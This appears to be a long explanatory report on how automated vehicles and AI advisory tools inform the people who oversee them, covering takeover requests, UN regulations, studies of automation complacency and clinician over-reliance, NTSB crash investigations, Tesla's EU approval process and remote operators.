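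Students who heard only why the car was braking drove no better than those who heard nothing, although the paper's abstract credits "why" messages with better driving. The reason helped only when drivers also heard what the car was doing. If the six measures are independent, there is also roughly a 6% chance that at least one would show such a strong effect by luck. The experiment is a good argument against announcing an action without its reason, but weak evidence that giving a reason makes takeovers safer.

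### Feeling informed and being informed

Drivers often like explanations even when their understanding doesn't improve. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler et al., 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with a baseline in an online experiment with 225 people. Participants gave better ratings when they received abstract information about the situation, but objective tests showed no improvement in their situation awareness.

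Drivers may do better with information they can connect directly to the road. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* tested head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. During takeovers, drivers generally reported the situation more accurately with augmented reality, which overlays information on the scene. With a marker on the relevant car, the driver doesn't have to work out where to look from the words "vehicle on the left".

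Wiehr and colleagues studied what drivers prefer. Their 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone. In every condition, a beep signalled them to take over 15 seconds before the zone. One condition used only the beep. The others added a general notice 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation straight after it, or an early notice that included the explanation.

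Participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone, but the conditions gave drivers different amounts of time to listen. If the explanation took about 14 seconds and started after the beep, it would have ended just before the construction zone. With early notice, the driver could hear all of it before the beep. How much drivers like an explanation may therefore depend heavily on when it starts.

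An explanation can also come after the takeover. In a 2018 simulator experiment, researchers gave 20 drivers the reason for each takeover request afterwards and gave 20 others no reason. The three takeover situations differed in how obvious their cause was. Drivers who received explanations felt they understood the system and its requests better, but they didn't trust or accept the system more. Explanations given afterwards can't help with the takeover they describe, though they might help a driver with the next one.

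Other evidence suggests that timing matters for trust. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan said in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations increase trust only if the car gives them before it acts. Koo and colleagues found that drivers accepted the car more when they heard the reason for its braking in advance. Drivers who heard both messages drove best but felt more anxious, so a manufacturer that chose its messages by asking customers how they felt might reject the safest option.

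A driver may respond late if they trust the system too much, or take over unnecessarily if they trust it too little. Manufacturers should therefore aim for trust that matches the system's reliability, and measure driving performance separately.

People also want explanations most when there is least time to give them. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) cites a survey in which people agreed that they needed explanations in near-crashes and emergencies, but less so in ordinary driving. The Stanford dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* describes four experiments, two in a simulator and two on public roads. Drivers strongly preferred to be kept informed, but too much information overwhelmed them. The dissertation recommends short messages.

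For an urgent takeover, the evidence favours a familiar alert that uses at least two senses, plus one piece of information that helps the driver choose what to do. There is much less evidence on whether to tell drivers which problem the software couldn't solve. Doing so seems most useful when the driver can't see the problem, such as a failed sensor or a closed lane beyond a bend, rather than when it is in plain view, such as a lorry lying across the road.

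### Giving the warning earlier

Another way to fit in an explanation is to send the request earlier. This is easy for predictable limits, such as the end of the mapped motorway. It is harder for a sudden hazard, because the car can't send a request before its sensors detect the problem. To give a 15-second warning at 100 km/h, the car must detect the hazard from 417 metres away.

Drivers don't use all the extra time to prepare. The review cites a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, in which drivers took over after 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds on average. This left most of the additional time for the manoeuvre itself. But a very early request can cause problems, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm or return to what they were doing.

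A two-stage warning can reduce this risk. Wiehr and colleagues cite research in which an early sound made drivers look at the road more and stop their other task sooner. The early notice could give the reason and the problem, and the later request could give only the action. A driver who already knows a lane is closed doesn't need to hear it again when it is time to steer.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose adapting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict the takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre after the driver has regained control. In a simulator experiment with 57 drivers at 100 km/h, buffers of about five to six seconds gave the best combination of safety and comfort. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a total budget of about eight to nine seconds.

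But every driver in that experiment received the same seven-second warning, so the drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds were those who had taken over within one or two seconds. They may have done better because they were more alert or skilled, or because the situation was easier, and a slower driver might not do as well with the same buffer. Researchers would have to vary the warning time at random to find out. An adaptive budget is still sensible, since a fixed one ignores the large differences between drivers, but it depends on a prediction that could be wrong for the people who need the most time.

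### Training the driver beforehand

Manufacturers can teach drivers much of what they need to know before any takeover request, including what the system is for, where its limits are, what the warning symbols mean and what the car does if nobody responds. A short signal is then enough to remind them during the takeover. This is an example of EASA's "latent explainability".

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Payre and colleagues in which trained drivers reacted faster than untrained ones to emergencies that required a takeover. The trained drivers' trust also matched the system's abilities better. Berger and colleagues' finding that practice reduces the benefit of informative cues is consistent with this, because people who know what to do need less help from the message.

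Drivers can't learn from training what is on the road at a particular moment, so the car still has to draw their attention to the hazard. Training is also difficult to guarantee. An airline can require its pilots to practise in a simulator every few months, but a carmaker has little control over whether somebody who borrows a friend's car has been trained. A driver who had a demonstration two years ago may not have received a real takeover request since. A safety case that relies on training has to account for these drivers.

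### Making safety independent of the driver

Earlier warnings and training help only if the driver responds, but a minimal risk manoeuvre protects people even if the driver has fallen asleep or misunderstood the request. In the sleep experiment above, the car raised the driver's reclined seat, sounded a tone and asked the driver to take over. If the driver had not taken over within 30 seconds, the car stopped by itself.

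If the car can always stop safely, a driver who doesn't understand the message causes a delay instead of a crash. The explanation then mainly helps the driver avoid an unnecessary stop, so its wording is less critical than when the driver has seven seconds to prevent a collision.

However, stopping can also be dangerous. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind, and the car may have requested a takeover because its sensors failed. The software's assessment of the situation may also be wrong, as when the Cruise car pulled over and dragged a pedestrian. A manufacturer therefore has to show that the stopping manoeuvre works under the conditions that cause the handover. If the manoeuvre does work, it protects people more reliably than a better message could.

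### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires both a warning and an automatic fallback. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car has to keep driving while it waits for a response, although it may slow down. It must intensify the warning within four seconds of the start of the demand. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre once at least ten seconds have passed, but it may begin immediately after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and normally slows down at no more than 4 m/s² until it stops.

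For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car has to send the request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. The table shows the minimum distance between the request and the event if the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Stopping distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
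| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 100 km/h, the total is almost twice the 194 metres that a car covers during the seven-second warning common in experiments. For an unplanned event, the car has to send the request as soon as it detects the problem, so the driver may have less room. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself instead of relying on a driver who has just looked up.

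The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. The driver has to stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car monitors signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it finds too little evidence that the driver is available, it gives a warning and then, within 15 seconds, a transition demand. Under these rules, a driver may watch a film but may not sleep.

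The regulation requires very little explanation in the request itself. The car must clearly instruct the driver to take control, with at least a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The manufacturer may add text or other symbols. So the action is the only one of the white paper's four needs that the signal must include. Ten seconds would be enough for about 25 spoken words, but the regulation relies on the fallback to protect a driver who doesn't understand the situation in time.

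That is a reasonable choice given the evidence. Regulators can check with a stopwatch whether a car waits ten seconds and then stops. A rule that guarantees understanding would be much harder to write, especially since drivers can rate a message highly without becoming more aware of the road. But a car could meet the existing rule without telling the driver why it is asking them to take over.

### Level 3 cars so far

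Few drivers have received such a request in their own car. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed there from 60 to 95 km/h. It also offered a version for up to 40 mph in California and Nevada. In 2024, BMW introduced a system for up to 60 km/h on the 7 Series in Germany. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to resume control, according to Liang and colleagues' study of time budgets.

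German media reported in January 2026 that Mercedes-Benz was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for the time being, because of low demand and high costs. China's industry ministry, by contrast, had approved two Level 3 models in December 2025 for trials on specified roads, a Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Companies chosen for the trials operate the cars, so private buyers can't yet use the systems under these approvals.

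Simulator participants know that a request is coming and may receive nine or 18 in a session. The owner of a Level 3 car might go for months without an urgent request, then get one in heavy rain with a child shouting in the back. Manufacturers could learn a great deal from the event recorders that Regulation 157 requires, but to find out whether an explanation helped, they would also have to record which message the driver received and how well the driver handled the car afterwards.

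## What does a supervising operator need to see?

A driver who receives a takeover request at least knows that something is wrong. In supervised autonomy, the car may steer smoothly towards a cyclist because its software didn't detect them. No alarm sounds and the dashboard looks normal, so the driver has to notice the error.

This makes supervision the hardest case for explanation during operation. Engineers can design a takeover request for a single moment when they know the driver needs help, but a supervisor needs information all the time, because nobody knows in advance which of the car's decisions will be wrong. The driver must also divide attention between this information and the road.

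*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) says an overseer needs both "epistemic access" (enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing) and "causal power" (the ability to intervene). The wheel and brake give a supervising driver plenty of causal power, but knowing when to use it is difficult.

### Seconds for a driver, minutes for a doctor

Suppose a car approaches a junction where a cyclist is crossing. A display shows the objects the software has detected and the path it has planned. The driver can recognise different kinds of errors by comparing the display with the road.

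| What the display shows | What the driver can conclude |
|---|---|
| No cyclist | The software has probably not detected the cyclist |
| The cyclist, and a path that cuts across in front | The software has detected the cyclist but plans badly |
| The cyclist, and a path that stops short of the junction | The plan looks safe |

In the first two cases, the driver has to brake and doesn't need to know why the network made the mistake. Delseny and colleagues therefore consider a causal account of the network's processing less important here.

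A doctor who reviews a computer's diagnosis has time to study the reasons behind it. If the model's diagnosis is pneumonia and the doctor suspects heart failure, the doctor needs those reasons to tell whether the model detected a shadow that the doctor overlooked or relied on something irrelevant.

The two supervisors also differ in what happens if they do nothing. The car carries out its decision unless the driver intervenes, so an inattentive driver accepts every error. A diagnosis usually has no effect until the doctor acts on it. The doctor can still approve a wrong diagnosis, but has to decide to do so.

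### What a display can show a driver

Many cars with supervised systems show a simple picture of the road on a screen, with symbols for nearby vehicles and a line for the planned path. The picture makes some errors easy to see, such as a path that leads into a closed lane, but a missing object is harder to spot. A driver who sees nine cars drawn correctly may well not notice that a tenth is missing.

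Augmented reality makes this comparison easier. If every car ahead has a marker except the one with its hazard lights on, the driver can spot the missing marker while watching the road. The display can also show the planned path on the road.

A separate screen takes the driver's eyes off the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after the driver looked up from a task inside the car, leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. The participants were driving manually, but the result suggests a strict limit on how long a supervisory display should take to read,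 since one that takes two seconds could contribute to a crash.

A display can also show how uncertain the software is. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a symbol that appeared when a simulated car's automation was uncertain about the situation. With the symbol, the 28 drivers kept a greater margin before a collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the system more.

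In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who could see how well the car was handling the conditions took control faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the car less.

These drivers apparently used the display instead of watching. That is sensible if the uncertainty estimate is reliable, but it turns supervision into something close to autonomy with handover. In a silent failure, the display would show nothing unusual and the driver would be looking elsewhere. An uncertainty display therefore needs the same supporting evidence as a takeover request.

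### What it is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known framework for these displays comes from research on robots at the US Army Research Laboratory, published in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen et al., 2014). An agent here is software that acts with some independence, and it is transparent when its operator can see its intentions, reasoning and expectations.

The model has three levels, which follow the components of situation awareness. Xu and colleagues describe the last level as covering the agent's future state, the consequences of its decision, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain these predictions are.

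| Level | Information | Ship avoiding a collision | Car changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions, goals and plans | Turning right to pass behind a ferry | Moving to the left lane |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The ferry is crossing from the right, so this ship must give way | The lorry ahead is slower |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | Likely to pass half a mile behind, unless the ferry slows down | Likely to fit the gap, but the car behind may accelerate |

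The ship's navigator has time to read all three cells and still object, but a driver on a motorway doesn't. The driver probably most needs to see the planned manoeuvre and the objects that affect it, with a warning only if the outcome is unusually uncertain. The model describes what an operator might want to know, but designers still have to decide how much to show at once.

For ships, van de Merwe (2023) divided the information into layers that follow the steps of the software: the detected objects, the risk picture, the planned actions and how the ship carries them out. This helps a navigator find where an error began. If a fishing boat is missing from the detected objects, the navigator can't rely on the risk picture or the plan. If the boat is there but the software classifies it as harmless, the error is in the risk assessment.

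*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes similar layers, built from labels, diagrams and simulations of the planned manoeuvre. A simulation shows the navigator where every ship should be in ten minutes, which would be hard to convey in words. All these displays rest on the assumption that they show what actually drives the software's decision.

### The automation conundrum

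Supervisors have little reason to keep looking for errors if they never see any. Saghafian and colleagues describe the "automation conundrum", a term from a 2017 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. As automation becomes more reliable, its operators pay less attention to it and know less about its state, so they are less able to intervene when it fails.

Better software can improve safety by less than the fall in its own error rate. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and its driver misses one error in ten, so one gets through every 10,000 km. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, it makes an error every 10,000 km. But if the driver now misses half of them, one gets through every 20,000 km, and the car and driver together are only twice as safe as before.

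Better software can even make the driver and software together less safe. If the software makes a fifth as many errors but the driver stops watching altogether, an error gets through every 5,000 km instead of every 10,000. These numbers are invented, and few drivers would go from missing one error in ten to missing all of them. But because drivers may watch less closely as the software improves, a manufacturer can't estimate the new risk by multiplying the new error rate by the share of errors that drivers missed with the old system.

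*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports one of the classic experiments on this effect. People in a simple flight simulator had to steer and manage fuel by hand while checking an automated system that corrected engine faults. They caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

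People did about equally badly at catching failures whether the automation's constant reliability was high or low, so they seem to have become inattentive more because it was consistent than because it was good. When checking the automation was their only task, they caught nearly all its failures, but the experiment was short, and drivers usually have a phone to distract them.

Rare hazards are also harder to see. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes and had to spot sudden, obvious hazards. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards. They did much better when half the clips contained one. People who don't expect a hazard may therefore need a longer look to notice it than people who do.

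Observations on real roads support this. According to the NTSB, several studies found that drivers used phones and other devices more, and looked away for longer, when a Level 2 system was on than when they drove manually. Newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led to much more of this distraction than the same manufacturer's earlier systems. In a fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

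### Does transparency keep supervisors alert?

If supervisors lose track of a reliable system, showing them more of what it is doing might help. The evidence on how well people judge a system when they look at it is encouraging, but there is much less evidence on whether they keep looking.

Van de Merwe and two colleagues reviewed 17 papers on transparency and human performance. They found signs that transparency helps people perform better without adding to their mental workload, both when they respond to an agent's proposals and when they supervise the agent.

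For his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 ship navigators to find out which information they need to avoid collisions, then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators. In the final experiment, which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The level of transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload.

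The workload result matters because a common objection to transparency is that it gives a busy person more to read. The navigators evidently coped with the extra layers, but they were professionals whose task was to interpret the display. A navigator who has watched the same system avoid every collision for six months may not open the risk picture at all.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested more directly whether people reject bad advice, in an experiment based on Chen's model. Thirty people directed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended plans. When participants could also see the agent's reasoning and expectations, they accepted more of its correct recommendations and rejected more of its wrong ones, with no increase in workload. But the agent was wrong often enough for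 participants to expect errors, which would not be true of a car that makes a dangerous mistake once a year.

Extra information doesn't always help an operator. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) examined a highly reliable but imperfect ship-collision aid. Some of its recommendations came with a measure of confidence, based on how difficult the situation was, to stop people from following the aid indiscriminately. As the title indicates, this did not work reliably. In another experiment, people supervising a route-planning agent performed worse and decided faster when they received ambiguous information about its reasoning. They may have stopped trying to interpret the information and simply agreed with the agent.

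A transparent display can help a supervisor who is already checking the system's decisions. To find out whether it also offsets the automation conundrum, researchers would have to let people use a very reliable system for weeks and then introduce a single failure. Few experiments approximate this design, because it is slow and expensive and yields only one useful observation per participant.

### Do explanations help doctors catch wrong answers?

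Doctors have time to study an explanation, so they should benefit from it more than drivers do. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians considered pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and judged how likely each of these was to be the cause.

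Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. For example, the biased model rated pneumonia as likely because a patient was at least 80 years old. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see explanations with the predictions (226) or predictions alone (231). The explanations were coloured maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the prediction. With the biased model, these areas had little to do with the disease, so an alert clinician could in principle have recognised the fault.

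Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore rules out the idea that explanations reliably restore a clinician's judgement, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

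The harm from bad predictions also exceeded the benefit from good ones. With explanations, the model would have to be unbiased for more than about two-thirds of patients to do more good than harm (9.1/(9.1 + 4.4) ≈ 0.67). Without explanations, it would have to be unbiased for more than about 80%. A hospital would hope for a much better model, but the calculation shows how much a tool's value depends on the doctor's ability to catch its errors.

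Coloured maps may be poor explanations. They show which area influenced the model's output but not what the model inferred from it, and clinicians may have little experience with them. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two other kinds of explanation in a study of 220 physicians who read chest X-rays. Local explanations marked the part of the X-ray behind the advice, while global explanations showed comparable images from earlier cases.

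When the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations, which mark the patient's own X-ray, and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Local explanations were better liked and made good advice more persuasive, but they did not protect physicians from bad advice.

Fluent written reasons may not protect doctors from wrong advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan a chatbot's advice on six cases. For half the physicians, they planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with correct advice, although all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial shows that physicians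 relied on wrong advice, but it can't show whether the reasons made them do so, because no group received advice without reasons.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) isolated that effect outside medicine. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, apparently because they took even a bad explanation as evidence for the answer.

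Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an AI's errors easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was drawn on the maze, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were about as hard to check as the maze was to solve made little difference.

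Some explanations are easier to check than others, which probably accounts for much of the conflict between the results. A doctor can't check a coloured patch on an X-ray without reading the X-ray again, but can check a claim that the patient's potassium is high against the laboratory report in a few seconds. A marker on a pedestrian is also quick for a supervising driver to check, because the driver can see whether the pedestrian is there. An explanation for a supervisor should therefore point to something the person can verify independently in the time available.

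Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked some participants to make their own decision first and made others wait for the AI's suggestion. This reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked these designs least. A hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before showing them the model's, but a driver supervising automated steering doesn't have time to choose an angle first.

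### Two Ford crashes

After a crash involving a supervised autonomous system, investigators need to know whether the driver lacked information or wasn't paying attention, because the remedies differ. The NTSB gathered unusually detailed evidence on this question when it investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to watch the road.

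In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph at night when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

The owner's manual omitted an important limit of the Ford's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Above 65 mph, the system does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The manual warned only in general terms that the system was not designed to avoid collisions. A separate emergency braking system was on, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect such a system to respond reliably to a stationary car at that speed at night.

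The driver therefore may not have known that the car would carry on at full speed. But he didn't need to know this to avoid the crash. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

A camera on the steering column recorded where the Ford's driver was looking during the last five seconds. He later said he had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

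| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, and none of his glances was long enough for him to recognise that the Honda wasn't moving. The car had warned him twice about looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

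Even so, the monitoring software classified him as attentive during the final five seconds. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also expects a warning once short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and requires a two-second look at the road to reset the count. By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit.

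The NTSB ruled out inexperience because the driver had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and showed in conversations with Ford that he understood the system. The agency attributed the crash to distraction that stemmed from overreliance. This convincingly explains the last 12 seconds, but a lack of information may have contributed to the distraction. A driver who knew that the car ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph might have been less willing to study a map at 75 mph.

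The other crash, in Philadelphia a week later, shows the limits of a display of detected objects. A Ford going about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, killing both of their drivers. According to the Ford's records, its sensors identified a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before the impact, when it was about 42 feet away. Until then, a display based on those sensors would not have shown the obstacle as a stopped car. A driver watching the road could have taken the mismatch between the display and the road as a warning, but the Ford's driver was under the influence of alcohol and was probably using a phone.

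The monitoring software had failed here too. The driver appeared to be holding the phone at the top of the steering wheel, in line with their view of the road. When investigators recreated the position, the software recorded that a person reading the phone was looking through the windscreen.

Drivers who are watching the road can also crash if they lack information about what the car will do. In a test-track experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable car for about half an hour before it failed to react to an object in its lane. The car reminded drivers to watch the road, and many had been told explicitly about its limits. Yet 21 hit the object while looking at it, because they expected the car to deal with it. These drivers could have used a clear sign that the car was not going to brake, whereas the San Antonio driver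 first needed something to make him look up.

General instructions didn't prevent either problem. The NTSB points out that drivers revise their understanding of a system as they use it, and months of uneventful driving can outweigh a warning in the manual. In a survey it cites, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, felt comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving.

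The NTSB therefore recommends better driver monitoring and systems designed to keep drivers involved. One option is shared steering, which lets the driver make small corrections without the system switching off. Research suggests that this improves engagement, partly because drivers can feel the car holding its lane less perfectly. Feeling these small imperfections may keep drivers more alert than another dashboard message would.

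### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems took effect in September 2024 and covers supervised driving systems in Europe and many countries elsewhere. It treats the driver as responsible throughout and focuses on keeping them engaged.

The car must monitor whether the driver is watching the road and, where the system requires it, holding the wheel. If the driver looks away for more than about five seconds, the car must request their attention, then give stronger warnings if they don't respond. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. After prolonged or repeated inattention, it must also prevent the driver from using the system again for the rest of the trip.

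The regulation also requires the car to show clearly whether the assistance is on, and to inform the driver of manoeuvres it is about to make and limits it has detected. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits to users and must not exaggerate its abilities. In terms of Chen's model, these duties mostly concern what the system is doing and will do next. There is no general duty to give the driver the reasons for a decision.

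This fits the evidence that drivers have no time to take in reasons. The weakness is more likely to be in how cars measure attention. The San Antonio case showed that limiting the length of a single glance away from the road does little unless the car also adds up short glances. In addition, a driver who is facing forward may be looking at a phone, as the Philadelphia case showed.

### Tesla's supervised system in late 2026

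Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and motorways while the driver watches. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026, but EU-wide approval needs a vote of the member states. Two earlier meetings of the responsible committee ended without a vote (The News International, *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech*, 2026), and the next is due on 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

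Support for EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software has grown during the autumn. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister backed quick approval in October. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) counted 12 of the 27 member states in favour after Italy's endorsement in November. On 4 December, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (Reuters, 2026) reported that France would also support it. Approval requires at least 15 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so a large country's support adds both a state and a large share of the population.

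Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission confirmed Tesla must make safety-related adjustments before it can receive EU-wide approval. The system's name has already changed from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving", the name used in the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). This is a small but relevant improvement, since the old name suggests that nobody needs to supervise.

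*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported in November that RDW had also approved a lower limit on how far the software can exceed the speed limit. Where the speed limit is 80 km/h, the software's maximum speed fell from 120 km/h to 88 km/h. If a hazard comes into view 150 metres ahead, the driver has 6.1 seconds to notice it and react at the new maximum, compared with 4.5 seconds at the old one. The driver gets this extra time without having to read or understand anything.

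A US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). The films show that the monitoring failed to keep some drivers awake, but they can't show how common this is, because nobody films the drivers who stay awake. Popa also reports that Tesla asked the authorities to keep the safety file behind the European approval confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what evidence there is on whether drivers are watching.

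The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light. Traffic lights are a good test of a supervisory display because a driver can quickly compare the colour on the screen with the real one. If a car runs a red light, a green light on the screen means it misread the signal, while a red one means it read the signal correctly but planned the wrong action.

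Outsiders can rarely tell afterwards whether a driver lacked information or wasn't paying attention. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three further deadly crashes in which federal filings recorded one of Tesla's systems as switched on, but the public versions of such filings are redacted. To tell, as the NTSB did for San Antonio, investigators need to know what the car had detected, what it showed the driver and where the driver was looking. American rules don't require cars with Level 2 systems to record any of this.

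## Where do remote operators fit?

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel may still depend on an employee in an office hundreds of miles away. When the car's software can't determine whether a road is closed, it can send a question to the employee, who looks at the camera images and replies. The employee neither drives the car nor rides in it, and the three levels of autonomy have no obvious place for this role.

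In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote operators. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries. They described the work in some detail but withheld several of the most useful numbers.

### Watching, advising and driving

In remote monitoring, a person watches vehicles from a distance and looks for problems. In remote assistance, the person gives a vehicle information or advice while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a wireless link.

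| Arrangement | Who decides what the vehicle does | Who steers and brakes | Who keeps it safe meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | The software | The software | The software; the person can raise an alarm |
| Remote assistance | The software, with a person's advice | The software | The software |
| Remote driving | The distant person | The distant person | The distant person, with the software as a backup if the link fails |

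A company may combine these roles. Zoox's staff monitor its robotaxis and also give advice when the software requests it. Waymo's agents answer one request, then return to a pool and wait for the next. Because they don't watch any particular car, the software has to detect problems, as it does in autonomy with handover.

The line between advising a car and driving it is less clear at low speeds. Tesla lets remote staff drive a stranded car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

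### A request from a blocked road

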